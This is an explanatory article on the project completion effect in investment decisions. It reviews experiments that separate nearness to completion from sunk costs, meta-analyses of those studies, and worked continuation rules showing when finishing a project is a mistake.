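# The Project Completion Effect: Why Nearly Finished Projects Are Hard to Stop

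## What is the project completion effect?

The project completion effect is people's greater willingness to continue a project when it is closer to being finished, regardless of how much has already been invested in it. It matters most when the project has become doubtful, for example because a rival product has overtaken it or its costs have exceeded any likely income. Psychologists and management researchers study it as one of several possible reasons why companies and governments continue projects that look like losing investments. For some time, researchers did not treat it as a separate cause. Projects near completion have usually also consumed a lot of money, and researchers tended to attribute the decision to continue to that spending.

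### The radar-blank plane

An experiment using a short questionnaire best shows how hard it is to stop a nearly finished project. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked college students in Ohio and Oregon to imagine being president of an airline company that had put 10 million dollars into research on a plane that conventional radar could not detect. When the project was 90 percent complete, another firm started selling one that was much faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10 percent of the research funds to finish the company's plane.

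A different group of 60 students read about the same company and the same superior rival, but with no project under way. In this version, an employee suggests using the last 1 million dollars of the research funds to start developing a radar-blank plane. Only 10 of the 60 students, or about 17 percent, would spend the money, compared with about 85 percent of those asked about finishing a plane already in development.

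(The wording is slightly untidy. Taken literally, the president has already invested the full 10 million and still has a tenth of the funds to spend. Later researchers read it as 9 million spent out of 10, and a variant in the same paper does speak of the last million dollars.)

Arkes and Blumer saw no obvious economic reason to finish the plane and attributed the gap to the money already spent. Students might also have turned down the proposed plane because a plane developed for 1 million dollars sounds cheap and inferior, so Arkes and Blumer raised the proposed cost to 10 million. Again, 10 of 60 students said yes. Arkes and Blumer also rewrote the story in the third person, about a company named Acme Airlines, to test whether people need to feel that the decision is their own. Fewer students now wanted to finish the plane, but the gap between finishing and starting stayed wide.

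| Version of the story | Already spent | Share complete | Still to pay | Said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You are president, plane under way | $9 million | 90% | $1 million | 41 of 48 |
| You are president, plane only proposed | nothing | 0% | $1 million | 10 of 60 |
| The same proposal at a higher price | nothing | 0% | $10 million | 10 of 60 |
| Acme Airlines, plane under way | $9 million | 90% | $1 million | 37 of 58 |
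| Acme Airlines, plane only proposed | nothing | 0% | $1 million | 2 of 37 |

In another version, Arkes and Blumer asked students to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. The average was 41 for the plane under way and 34 for the proposed one. They could not tell whether the greater optimism about the plane under way led people to continue or resulted from their decision to continue.

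In the second and third columns of the table, the money spent and the plane's progress vary together. Where the company has spent 9 million dollars, the plane is 90 percent complete, and where it has spent nothing, there is no plane. A president who cannot bear to write off 9 million dollars would say yes to the unfinished plane, but so would one who hardly thinks about the money and hates to leave a nearly finished project undone. Both could easily say no to the proposal. The students' answers fit either president, so the result cannot be attributed to spending rather than progress, a problem researchers call a confound.

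Suppose a company's project has a total budget *B*, and spending keeps pace with progress. When a share *c* of the work is complete, the company has spent *cB*, and the remaining cost, the amount still needed to finish, is (1 − *c*)*B*. If *B* is 10 million dollars and *c* is 0.9, the company has spent 9 million and has 1 million left to spend. Any increase in *c* therefore brings the project closer to completion, raises the money spent and lowers the remaining cost at the same time.

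The original proposal matched the remaining cost of 1 million dollars but left the two planes unequal. The higher-priced proposal addresses the concern about a cheap plane, but it requires 10 million dollars, while the president with the unfinished plane needs only 1 million. Neither comparison holds both the plane and the cost constant, and neither separates the amount already spent from how close the project is to completion.

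Arkes and Blumer based their confidence on the pattern across many stories, not just the one about the plane, and some of those stories had nothing to complete. They warned that their more complex stories were "less pure" than their simple ones, and that ruling out every other explanation of a complex story is close to impossible.

Eight years later, *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions* (Conlon and Garland, 1993) became the first of the works discussed here to state this problem explicitly. It pointed to the plane scenario and to a 1990 study by Howard Garland, its second author. Garland had reused the scenario with five levels of past investment instead of two, and willingness to continue rose linearly with the share of the budget spent. Completion rose with spending in that study too, so the increase could just as well be due to being closer to the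 finish, even though a response that grows with the amount spent looks like better evidence for the effect of past spending than a single yes-or-no comparison.

Researchers doing related work have noticed the same problem. Ting (2009), in *The Effect of Goal Distance on Goal Value and Escalation of Commitment*, observed that high past spending tends to come with progress towards a goal, and also with hidden information about what the project will pay. Dredge, Delgado and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Sunk Time and Project Completion on Decisions to Continue*, suspected the same flaw in an earlier finding about past spending of time rather than money.

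People also mix the two motives outside the laboratory. Arkes and Blumer open their paper with two senators defending the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, whose funding Congress was reviewing in late 1981. Senator Denton appealed only to the 1.1 billion dollars already invested. Senator Sasser objected to stopping "at this late stage of development" and, in the same sentence, to wasting "funds already invested". Arkes and Blumer count both as sunk cost arguments, which seems right for Denton. Sasser's argument is harder to classify, and he may not have separated the two motives himself.

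### Sunk costs, escalation and completion

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that nobody can recover. Under standard economic theory, it should not affect a decision, because it is the same whichever option a person picks. Arkes and Blumer illustrate this with an example adapted from the economist Richard Thaler. A man wins a free ticket to a football game, and his friend pays 12 dollars for one. When a blizzard begins, the man with the free ticket decides that the game is not worth the cold, but his friend insists on going so as not to waste the 12 dollars. The friend has lost that money whether or not he goes, so he is only choosing whether to sit through the game in the snow.

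The friend shows the sunk cost effect, which Arkes and Blumer define as a greater tendency to continue an endeavour after investing money, effort or time in it. They add that the earlier investment motivates the decision to continue. The plane scenario establishes the tendency, but not that the earlier investment motivates it.

Escalation of commitment is a broader term for continuing or increasing investment in a course of action despite evidence that it is failing, whatever the reason. (Stopping or redirecting a failing project is called de-escalation.) Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, treat the sunk cost effect as one of several drivers of escalation, including the wish to justify an earlier decision. They also note that researchers have often confused the sunk cost effect with the completion effect. The students who would finish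 the radar-blank plane were escalating, but what drove them is disputed.

The project completion effect is a greater willingness to continue a project because it is nearer to being finished, with money already spent held constant. Unless an experiment holds that spending constant, its result can't be credited to completion. *Looking forward and looking back* (Moon, 2001) describes sunk costs, which lie in the past, and project completion, which lies ahead, as conflicting frameworks for explaining the same escalation, but proposes that both pressures act on a person at once.

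That difference also affects how harshly to judge someone who continues a project. By the ordinary economic standard, the decision should ignore past spending but can reasonably consider the remaining cost, which is usually small near the end. The completion effect is therefore not necessarily an error, and whether finishing is rational depends on the case.

### Decisions about unfinished things

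The friend with the football ticket has paid in full and only has to decide whether to use it, which researchers call a utilization decision. The company president has to decide whether to spend more money to finish the radar-blank plane. Researchers call this a progress decision, which is a choice about whether to put more resources into an unfinished project that pays off only if finished.

Roth and colleagues distinguish utilization decisions from progress decisions by asking whether the benefit requires further investment, and whether it is available now or only once the project is finished. In their example of a utilization decision, a person buys a theatre ticket, and then a friend proposes an Italian dinner for the same evening. The person would prefer the dinner but goes to the play because the ticket is paid for. Their example of a progress decision is Concorde, the supersonic airliner.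 It was significantly more expensive than expected from the early stages of development, and its financial success was unclear, but its backers found new funds to finish it, arguing that the large sum already invested should not go to waste.

The two kinds of decision also differ in what a person loses by stopping. Someone who skips the play gives up an evening at the theatre and may well have a better one at dinner, while someone who abandons a half-built aircraft has no aircraft. Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) explain in *Throwing good effort after bad* that refusing to invest further in a progress decision means missing the outcome and losing everything put in so far. (They study mental effort, which can be a sunk cost just as money can.) In practice, a company can sometimes recover part of the loss by selling equipment or reusing research, but the contrast with a theatre ticket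 still holds.

The distinction is essential to the completion effect because a theatre ticket, unlike a project, can't be partly complete. If people who paid more for a ticket are keener to use it, nearness to completion can't be the reason, and the sunk cost effect is almost the only explanation left. With an unfinished project, both effects could be at work. So evidence that past spending sways people's decisions about tickets does not settle what sways their decisions about half-built planes, although both kinds of evidence have been labelled the sunk cost effect. Roth and colleagues complain that discussing the two kinds of decision interchangeably compares apples with oranges.

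Some everyday cases are hard to attribute to either the sunk cost effect or the project completion effect alone. Arkes and Blumer suspect that people watch many bad films to the end because they have already spent several minutes and a few dollars by the time they realise how poor the film is. They may be right, but a viewer an hour in is also an hour closer to finding out how the story ends, so sunk cost is confounded with closeness to completion, as it is in the radar-blank plane example.

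### Two projects that pull money and nearness apart

Spending and completion usually rise together, but Conlon and Garland give an example in which the project with more spent on it is less complete. A research manager has surplus funds at the end of the year and two projects that could use them.

One project should take five years and is in its third. It is about 50 percent complete and has cost $12 million. Seven engineers have spent about 40 percent of their time on it since it began. The other project should take nine months and is 90 percent complete, with one month left. It has cost $200,000, and two engineers have put a quarter of their effort into it.

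The five-year project has absorbed 60 times as much money as the nine-month project. It has also taken the equivalent of more than five years of one engineer's full-time work, compared with roughly four months. A manager who responds to sunk costs should therefore favour the five-year project, while a manager who responds to completion should fund the nine-month project, which has cost very little and is almost finished. In the radar-blank plane story, both managers would make the same choice. Here they would choose differently, so it is possible in principle to tell them apart.

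The example is an illustration without data, and it separates completion from past spending but not from remaining cost. If spending keeps pace with progress in both projects, the five-year project needs roughly another 12 million dollars and the nine-month project needs about 22,000. A manager who picks the nine-month project might feel drawn to finish it, but he might also have noticed that another 22,000 dollars would give him a finished product next month.

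Many companies review new products at scheduled points called gates. In *The Stage-Gate Idea to Launch System*, Cooper describes gates as quality checks and as points where a company decides whether to invest in a project or kill it. In the scheme that Stage-Gate publishes, a project can also be put on hold or sent back for more work. The last gate is the final review before launch, when a project is about as close to completion as any reviewer will see it. If being close to completion makes people less willing to stop a project, bad projects should pass this gate more easily than any earlier one.

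## What happens when experiments separate completion from money already spent?

After their two imaginary projects, Conlon and Garland ran two experiments that varied the money spent independently of the share of work complete. A student might read about a project that had spent 9 million dollars of a 10 million dollar budget and was only 10 percent complete, or one that had spent 1 million and was 90 percent complete. In both experiments, students were more willing to put another million dollars into a project that was nearly finished. The amount the company had already spent had no reliable effect on that decision.

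### The submarine project

In the first experiment, 582 business students from three American universities played the president of Polymer Corporation, which had budgeted 10 million dollars for a sonar-scrambling material for submarines. Some students read that the company had spent 1, 5 or 9 million dollars, while others learned only the budget. Some also read that the engineering department considered the project 10, 50 or 90 percent complete, while others read nothing about its progress. Everyone then learned about a competitor's product, which was either cheaper and easier to bond underwater than Polymer's or more expensive and harder to bond. In total, 15 to 20 students read each of the 32 versions of the story.

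The main question was how likely the student was, from 0 to 100 percent, to authorise the next million dollars. The table gives the average answers, with the two competitor versions combined.

| Already spent | Completion not stated | 10% complete | 50% complete | 90% complete | All students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 59.8 | 63.3 | 65.8 | 73.0 | 65.5 |
| $1 million | 64.3 | 57.0 | 59.8 | 66.1 | 61.9 |
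| $5 million | 69.1 | 58.2 | 70.6 | 76.0 | 68.5 |
| $9 million | 66.5 | 60.7 | 59.8 | 74.6 | 65.4 |
| All students | 65.1 | 59.8 | 64.2 | 72.4 | |

The bottom row shows the completion effect. Average willingness rose from 59.8 percent for a project 10 percent complete to 64.2 percent at the halfway point and 72.4 percent at 90 percent complete. If completion made no difference, chance would produce differences this large less than once in a thousand experiments. Most of the rise came after the halfway point. When Conlon and Garland compared the groups in pairs, students with a project 90 percent complete were more willing than every other group, but the gap between 10 and 50 percent was small enough to be due to chance.

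The right-hand column shows no such trend. Willingness was highest among students who had spent $5 million, and the differences between spending levels could easily have arisen by chance.

Conlon and Garland suggest that past spending might influence people indirectly, because they believe that each dollar spent brings them closer to the goal. Students who were told only about spending or only about progress provide a test of this idea. If it is right, those who knew only that 9 million of the 10 million dollars was gone should have assumed that the project was nearly finished and been keener to continue. They averaged 66.5 percent, against 64.3 for students who knew only that 1 million was gone. Students who knew only the project's progress averaged 63.3 percent when it was 10 percent complete and 73.0 when it was 90 percent complete. Each average is based on about 36 people, so a modest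 effect of spending is possible, but it was much weaker than the effect of being told about progress directly.

The students also said how likely they were to commit all the money left in the budget, which was 9 million dollars when the company had spent 1 million and 1 million when it had spent 9 million. Average willingness rose with past spending, from 36.9 percent at 1 million dollars spent to 47.5 at 5 million and 60.1 at 9 million, but this may only reflect a preference for risking less money. Completion raised willingness on this question too, from 44.6 percent at 10 percent complete to 54.6 at 90 percent.

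(For students with 9 million already spent, the next million and all the money left were the same million. They still gave an average of 65.4 percent to one question and 60.1 to the other, so small differences in these answers probably don't mean much.)

### Bad news and nearly finished projects

The quality of the competitor's product had a bigger effect than completion. Students put their chance of spending the next million at an average of 77.1 percent when the rival product was inferior and 53.7 percent when it was superior. That difference of about 23 points is almost twice the 12.6-point gap between projects that were 10 and 90 percent complete.

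Conlon and Garland also tested whether the effect of a superior rival depended on how close the project was to completion. If being nearly finished made people dismiss bad news, a superior rival should have reduced their willingness to continue by less. They found no significant interaction between the two factors. Students with a nearly finished project were more willing to continue whichever rival they faced, but they seemed to react to a superior rival as strongly as students whose project had barely begun.

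This matters for the claim about the last gate because a reviewer could fully account for bad news and still approve a bad project. If the effects of completion and the competitor add up, students facing a superior rival would average about 48 percent willingness to fund a project that is 10 percent complete and about 61 percent for one that is 90 percent complete. A manager with those averages who stops any project below 50 percent would stop the early project and continue the late one, even though the bad news lowered her willingness by the same amount in both cases. Completion would also raise her willingness to fund good projects, so a high pass rate late in development would not show that reviewers had become worse at telling good projects from bad ones.

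The experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between completion levels in how students reacted to the competitor. Each combination of competitor and completion level had about 73 students, and a rough calculation from the spread of their answers suggests that a difference of less than about ten points could have gone undetected. A drop in the reaction from 23 points early on to 13 near completion would matter a lot to a company trying to stop bad launches.

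Nearness to completion may also have changed how students saw the news about the competitor. They rated the competitor's threat from 0 to 100, and the average fell from 67.4 for projects 10 percent complete to 57.6 for those 90 percent complete. Conlon and Garland worry that enthusiasm about progress might interfere with a critical look at the competition. The lower ratings could also be reasonable, because a rival product already on sale is a bigger threat to a company with years of development ahead than to one about to launch. In their second experiment the ratings differed by only about 3 points, 73.6 against 70.6, which could be chance.

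The effect of completion also did not depend on whether the news about the project was good or bad. Conlon and Garland had thought that the effects of completion and past spending might disappear when the news was good, since a president whose project is doing well has less need to justify having started it. Many experiments on escalation had given participants only bad news, partly because continuing is clearly unwise only when a project is going badly. The effect of completion on good projects is easy to overlook, because few people investigate a decision to finish a promising product.

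### Keeping the remaining budget the same

Two weaknesses in the first experiment might explain why it found no sunk cost effect. Its submarine story differed slightly from the one in earlier studies, and whenever more money had been spent, less remained in the budget. For the second experiment, Conlon and Garland gave Arkes and Blumer's original story to 226 business students at one university. The competitor's product was now always superior.

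The company had spent either 1 million or 9 million dollars, and the project was either 10 or 90 percent complete. Only some students read what the budget was. It was 10 million if the company had spent 1 million and 18 million if it had spent 9 million, so 9 million remained in both cases. Conlon and Garland also varied who was responsible for the initial investment. Some students read that they had made the decision, and others that they were newly hired consultants advising a company whose president had already invested the money.

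Average willingness to spend the next million was 39.5 percent for projects 10 percent complete and 58.4 percent for projects 90 percent complete. Past spending had no significant effect on any of the questions. Its apparent influence on willingness to spend all the remaining money disappeared, while completion still raised that average from 29.6 to 41.2 percent. Neither knowing the budget nor being responsible for the original decision made a significant difference, although Conlon and Garland doubt that a short written story made anyone feel very responsible.

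In both experiments, nobody told the students how much it would cost to finish the project. This is a gap because someone who hears that a project is 90 percent complete may reasonably expect it to need little more money. One way to estimate the remaining cost is to assume that each percent of the project still to be done will cost as much as each percent already done. If a company has spent *S* dollars and completed a share *c* of the project, finishing it will then cost *S*(1 − *c*)/*c*. The table applies this formula to the second experiment.

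| Already spent | Share complete | Cost to finish at the same pace | Average willingness to spend the next million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | $9 million | 40.4% |
| $9 million | 10% | $81 million | 38.7% |
| $1 million | 90% | about $0.1 million | 58.8% |
| $9 million | 90% | $1 million | 58.0% |

A student who did this calculation should have been much less willing to fund the project in the second row than the one in the first, because the second project needs nine times as much money. Students who knew the budget also knew that only 9 million dollars remained. Yet the averages differ by less than 2 points. Even more oddly, students in the first experiment whose company had spent nine tenths of its budget on a tenth of the work put their chance of spending the last million at 60.7 percent, slightly higher than students whose company had done the same amount of work for 1 million.

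Most students seem to have taken the percentage complete at face value and not used the spending figure to work out what finishing would cost. This is good evidence that they didn't carefully calculate the remaining cost, but weaker evidence that they didn't loosely assume a nearly finished project must be cheap to finish. Experiments that also give people a sales price can test this better, and people in those experiments often finished nearly complete projects even when it was a bad investment.

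Conlon and Garland acknowledge that some of their combinations were extreme. A project that is 90 percent complete after using a tenth of its budget suggests poor forecasting, and they question whether a company would let a project spend 90 percent of its budget to get 10 percent of the way without investigating or ending it much earlier. They included such cases because a strong test needs projects with high spending and little progress, or the reverse. But this meant that students had to judge projects they would rarely see at work, and some may have ignored whichever number seemed wrong.

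### Managers, time and a result that partly disagrees

Conlon and Garland called for a replication with practising managers. In *Too Close to Quit*, Garland and Conlon (1998) ran one with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. They reported "overwhelming support" for the importance of completion and found no typical sunk cost effects. They interpreted this as goal substitution, in which finishing the project becomes more important than the original aim, such as profit.

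The bank managers are the most useful addition, because they make it harder to dismiss the effect as a mistake that people stop making once they have some business experience. But *Too Close to Quit* measures what people intend to invest rather than what they did invest, and it comes from the same two researchers as the 1993 experiments. Results from other researchers are a better check on whether past spending has no effect once completion is accounted for.

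Moon provided such a check with 340 participants and reached a different conclusion. Past spending and completion both contributed to people's commitment, and they also interacted, so the influence of past spending depended on how complete the project was. In addition, the effect of spending was curved, which means that equal increases in spending did not have equal effects. (Moon also tested an explanation based on marginal utility, the value of one additional unit of something, and the responses did not support it.)

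The curve may help explain why the two sets of results differ. If willingness rises with spending up to a point and then levels off or falls, comparing 1 million with 9 million dollars could miss much of the effect. Conlon and Garland's second experiment used only those two amounts. Their first also included 5 million, and the averages rose from 61.9 to 68.5 percent, then fell to 65.4 percent. Chance could explain that pattern, so it doesn't confirm Moon's result, but it makes an effect of past spending more plausible than the second experiment alone would suggest.

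An interaction also makes it harder to say which effect is stronger. If past spending matters at some stages of a project and hardly at all at others, the answer depends on which stages an experiment includes. Moon found that completion matters, as did Conlon and Garland, but their results differ on whether past spending adds anything.

Experiments can also separate completion from time already spent. Dredge and colleagues had suspected that completion explained an earlier result about time spent. Billings and Thorsteinson (2023), in *Sunk Cost and Completion Effects in Progress Decisions Involving Time*, varied completion and past investment across 10 stories. Both increased people's willingness to continue, but completion was the stronger predictor in a regression, which estimates each factor's contribution while holding the other constant. This is a conference poster, so it deserves less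 weight than a full paper, but using 10 stories makes the result less dependent on the wording of any one story.

Other experiments on time have also found strong completion effects and weaker effects of time already spent. Time already spent had a larger effect when people were trying to accomplish something, such as writing a paper for a class, than when they were doing something for enjoyment, such as watching a television show. The effect persisted even when people knew they had enough time to complete an alternative project. However, researchers found no effect of time already spent when they measured behaviour. They also found none when they presented the same situation as a written story, so the difference between real and imagined decisions can't fully explain the result. Time already spent may not matter in that particular task.

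Willingness to continue may not rise steadily as a project moves forward. Early on, people may invest to find out whether a project will work, and near the end they may invest to get it finished. Both motives are relatively weak halfway through, when the riskiness of the decision appears to make the most difference. Average willingness in Conlon and Garland's first experiment did not dip at 50 percent, but their scenario did not vary risk in the same way and started at 10 percent complete, when some of the early uncertainty might already have gone.

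If risk matters most at the halfway point, reviewers may respond more to warnings then than just before launch. That pattern would be closer to the claim about the last gate than the 1993 results, which showed only a general increase in willingness. But sensitivity to risk is not quite the same as sensitivity to evidence that a project is bad. A person can be very cautious about a risky project without being good at judging whether it will fail.

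### Are sunk cost effects really completion effects?

After their two experiments, Conlon and Garland found it tempting to suggest that what researchers had been calling a sunk cost effect might really be a desire to finish. They did not claim that sunk cost effects never occur, and that caution was right, because the effect also appears where there is nothing to finish. Roth and colleagues combined 38 samples of utilization decisions, such as whether to use a theatre ticket, and found an average sunk cost effect of 0.58 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so this scale allows comparisons between experiments that asked different questions.)

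The claim is more plausible for unfinished projects. Across 62 samples of progress decisions, Roth and colleagues found an average sunk cost effect of 0.44 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.62. They estimate that about 75 more samples with no effect would lower that average to 0.2, so unpublished null results are unlikely to account for all of it. In Conlon and Garland's experiments, the gap between projects 10 and 90 percent complete was about 0.5 standard deviations in the first and 0.7 in the second. The gap between 1 million and 9 million dollars spent was about 0.1 in the first and close to zero in the second.

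It isn't clear how much of Roth and colleagues' average of 0.44, which seems to contradict Conlon and Garland, comes from past spending. They included experiments that varied the money spent, and in some experiments of this kind the project also became more complete as spending rose. They describe their results as net effects, which other influences may have affected, and say that this is especially true of progress decisions. The average is good evidence that people are more willing to continue when they have spent more, but it doesn't show whether they would be if the project were no closer to completion.

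Roth and colleagues did not record completion, so their results don't show whether it inflates the average sunk cost effect. They did record whether each sample controlled for "confounding factors", and the samples that did not had smaller effects, but they used the term to mean whether anyone supervised the participants, for example in a laboratory or classroom. Supervised samples of progress decisions had an average effect of 0.67, while unsupervised ones had an average of −0.20, which was not reliably different from zero. Perhaps supervised students read the stories more carefully, or perhaps the two groups differed in other ways.

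Comparing the two kinds of decision is more informative. If being near completion added a lot to the effect in unfinished projects, we might expect a larger effect in decisions about those projects than in decisions about tickets. The effect was slightly smaller for projects, although the difference could easily be chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that completion greatly inflates the average, because tickets and projects also differ in many other ways.

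Roth and colleagues found larger sunk cost effects in progress decisions when more time had passed between the first investment and the later decision. The average effect was 0.71 standard deviations for the longest delays and about zero for the shortest, although only four samples had short delays. Roth and colleagues suggest that elapsed time may count as an investment. But a project that has run for longer is usually also closer to completion, so the pattern could partly reflect a desire to finish.

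Other reviews leave the question open. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combined 20 experiments and found a large sunk cost effect that was stronger for information technology projects. But combining experiments can't separate spending from progress if the original experiments did not. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) compared many possible causes of escalation. According to *The psychology of project termination*, which cites their review, completion is one of the three causes that researchers have studied most, along with sunk costs and self-justification.

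Completion probably doesn't explain all of Arkes and Blumer's original result either. They asked some students about finishing a plane and others about starting one, whereas every project in Conlon and Garland's second experiment was already under way. People may be reluctant to start something new for reasons unrelated to past spending or how close a project is to completion. Most likely, completion explains much of what looked like a sunk cost effect in unfinished projects, and past spending has a smaller effect that appears in only some experiments.

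### Students, stories and real decisions

Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical scenarios, which were used in 58 of the 62 samples of progress decisions that Roth and colleagues combined. A student who says there is a 60 percent chance that she would spend another million dollars loses nothing if the project fails, and has no colleagues who have worked on it for years. Real managers have more reason to be careful, but also more reason to become attached to a project, so it is hard to say whether these experiments exaggerate or understate the completion effect.

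The use of students is a more specific problem for the evidence on sunk costs. In progress decisions, the average sunk-cost effect was 0.55 standard deviations in 46 student samples and −0.21 in 12 samples of other people, though the second figure was not reliably different from zero. The difference between the groups was no longer reliable once Roth and colleagues accounted for other features of the experiments. Only three of their samples were of non-students familiar with economic decisions, too few to conclude much about experienced managers. Garland and Conlon's results with bank managers suggest that completion matters to such people, but we can't tell how large the effect is at work from one sample answering questions about an imagined investment.

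People may treat past spending differently when their decisions have consequences inside the experiment. Roth and colleagues describe a computer game by Friedman and colleagues (2007) in which participants used a limited budget to sail between islands and dig for treasure. When deciding whether to keep digging or leave, most ignored how much they had spent on reaching the island. This result is a reason not to assume that past spending always affects decisions, but the game doesn't test completion, because a player who keeps digging is not 90 percent of the way to a known result.

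*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports preregistered replications of older escalation experiments, in which researchers commit to their methods and analysis before collecting data. It found partial support for Barry Staw's well-known 1976 experiment on personal responsibility. That experiment did not separate completion from past spending, so its replication neither strengthens nor weakens Conlon and Garland's result. A preregistered version of their design would be a much more direct test of that result if it stated the cost to finish and had enough participants to detect a weaker reaction to bad news near the end of a project.

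## When is finishing a nearly complete project a mistake?

Finishing is a mistake when the company would be better off stopping. A company should continue a project if the project's chance of success times its value when finished, less the remaining cost, exceeds what the company could recover by stopping now. If *p* is the chance of success, *V* the finished value, *R* the remaining cost and *S* the recoverable amount, it should continue when

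*pV* − *R* > *S*

This rule does not include money already spent or the share of work complete. The share complete still matters indirectly, because progress usually lowers the remaining cost and may raise the chance of success. Someone who follows the rule exactly will therefore often be keener to continue a project near its end. The completion effect is an error only when it leads people to continue a project that they should stop under the rule.

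The finished value is what the project will earn minus the costs of launching and running it, so it can be negative. Anyone who cares about harm to outsiders should subtract that harm too. The remaining cost should include what the money and staff could earn elsewhere.

### A 10 million dollar project

Suppose a project has a budget of $10 million, spending keeps pace with progress, and the company is certain it can finish but would recover nothing by stopping. The table shows what the company would gain or lose by finishing instead.

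| Value when finished | 10% complete, $9 million to go | 90% complete, $1 million to go |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million | loses $3 million, so stop | gains $5 million, so finish |
| $0.6 million | loses $8.4 million, so stop | loses $0.4 million, so stop |

Finishing a nearly complete project is a mistake when the remaining cost exceeds the value of the finished asset. If a project costs 10 million dollars, spent evenly as work progresses, and the finished asset is worth 6 million, continuing is worthwhile only once the project is 40 percent complete. A manager who stops at 10 percent and finishes at 90 percent is therefore right both times, even though her behaviour looks like a completion effect. If the asset is worth only 0.6 million, continuing at 90 percent is an error, because the remaining cost doesn't fall to 0.6 million until the project is 94 percent complete.

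A sensible decision to finish can look bad in the final accounts. A company that spends 10 million dollars in total on an asset worth 6 million loses 4 million. An auditor might call that escalation, but stopping at 90 percent would have lost 9 million. Any mistake came earlier, when the company started the project or failed to stop it in time.

In the table, the mistake of continuing also costs less when the project is nearly complete. Finishing the asset worth 0.6 million dollars at that stage increases the loss from 9 million to 9.4 million, while continuing at 10 percent completion adds 8.4 million. If the finished asset's value isn't negative, the most a company can waste by finishing is the remaining cost plus whatever it could have recovered by stopping. The waste can exceed that limit if the value is negative, for example because the company will sell each unit at a loss or have to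 recall the product.

Finishing can also be a mistake when a company could get more by selling the unfinished project, even if the remaining cost is small. Chi, in *Optimal Stopping Rule for a Project with Uncertain Completion Time*, models projects that still pay something if a company ends them before they meet their original aims. Suppose a rival offers 5.5 million dollars for the 6 million dollar asset when it is 90 percent complete. The company should sell, since finishing would bring in only 5 million after the last payment.

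The online essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* summarises a similar argument among biologists about animals. Savannah sparrows defend their nests more fiercely as the eggs get closer to hatching. They may be responding to the effort they have already spent, or to the fact that a nest near hatching needs less further care than a new one. An experiment with mice separated past effort from future benefit by removing four pups from litters of eight a few hours before a male intruder arrived. The mothers defended the remaining four about as fiercely as mothers who had only ever raised four. Past effort made no visible difference, although the experiment didn't vary how close the pups were to independence.

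### Why "the next million" is the wrong question

Conlon and Garland asked students about the next million dollars, but what that money achieves depends on the project's stage. In the 10 million dollar example, it finishes a project that is 90 percent complete but brings one that is 10 percent complete only to 20 percent. Preferring to fund the nearly finished project may therefore be sensible.

Keeping the remaining budget equal does not solve this problem. In *Too Close to Quit*, the completion effect appeared whether the money left in the budget was unknown, constant or smaller when more had been spent. This makes it unlikely that students were just reacting to the size of the remaining budget. But the money a company has left is different from the money it needs to finish the project. With 9 million dollars in the budget, a project that needs 1 million more is still a much better prospect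 than one that needs all 9 million.

The students also didn't know what the finished product would be worth. Suppose two of them would finish the project when it is 90 percent complete. One assumes the product will earn 6 million dollars despite the superior rival, and the other expects 0.6 million. Only the second is making a mistake, but both give the same answer on the questionnaire.

A decision to continue an early project is just as hard to judge, because the next stage of spending may reveal whether the project is worth finishing. Suppose a project is 10 percent complete and needs 9 million dollars more. There is a 20 percent chance that the product will be worth 30 million and an 80 percent chance that it will be worth nothing. A company that had to commit all 9 million now should stop, because the product's expected value is only 6 million. But if spending the next million will reveal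 whether the product will succeed, the company can spend that first and the other 8 million only if it will. The expected gain is then 0.2 × (30 − 8) − 1, or 3.4 million dollars, so it makes sense to fund the next stage without committing to finish.

Conlon and Garland wrote that their explanation, goal substitution, does not make completion effects any more rational than sunk cost effects. That's fair if finishing has replaced profit as the student's goal. However, a student who still cares about profit and expects the last million to pay for itself could answer their question the same way.

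### What happens when people know the sales price?

An experiment can identify mistaken decisions if participants know what the finished project is expected to sell for, because they can then calculate whether finishing makes economic sense. In *Deciding Whether to Complete or Terminate an Unfinished Project*, Boehne and Paese (2000) gave participants this information about a hypothetical real estate development. They varied the expected sales price, how complete the development was and how much the developer had already spent. They also held participants accountable for their decisions, which should have discouraged careless answers.

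Many participants still chose to finish when doing so lost money, and the amount already spent had almost no effect. Conlon and Garland found the same about past spending. The choices to finish at a loss matter more here, because Conlon and Garland's experiments could not show that anyone had made a mistake. A participant who finishes a development that will sell for less than the remaining cost can't be relying on a reasonable guess of her own about its value, unless she distrusts the stated price.

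This is the best evidence that the completion effect includes real errors. It doesn't show how often people make such errors at work, because the development was imaginary. Some decisions to finish are still sound. Participants were right to finish when the price was high enough, and a developer with one month of work left on a saleable building should usually finish it.

People can easily include past spending in the calculation by accident. In *The critical point*, Meyer (2013) gave a project decision to employees and contractors of a South African mining company attending a nine-day course on managing capital projects. They could use pocket calculators, and the course had covered return on investment. The project had a planned cost of 350 million rand and an expected return of 25 percent, which implies a benefit of 437.5 million. Its estimated total cost had since risen to 450 million.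 Some participants were told that the project was 3 months into a revised 15-month schedule, and others that it was 9 months in.

| | After 3 months | After 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Already spent | R100 million | R285 million |
| Remaining cost | R350 million | R165 million |
| Recoverable by stopping | R40 million | R100 million |
| Benefit less remaining cost | R87.5 million | R272.5 million |
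| Chose to continue | 31 of 37 | 34 of 44 |

Meyer says the best option is to terminate a project once it passes a critical point, where the estimated total investment equals the estimated benefit. This project had passed that point, with an estimated investment of 450 million rand and an estimated benefit of 437.5 million, but the investment figure includes money the company had already spent. By the continuation rule, finishing was worth 87.5 million rand early on, when stopping was worth 40 million, and 272.5 million later, when stopping was worth 100 million. If the benefit was reasonably certain, the 80 percent of participants who continued were right.

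Doubt about the benefit would matter much more in the early version. If the project would deliver either the full 437.5 million or nothing, continuing after 3 months would require at least an 89 percent chance of success, compared with 61 percent after 9 months. Participants should therefore have been more willing to continue after 9 months, but slightly fewer did (77 percent, compared with 84 percent after 3 months). With so few participants, that difference could easily be due to chance.

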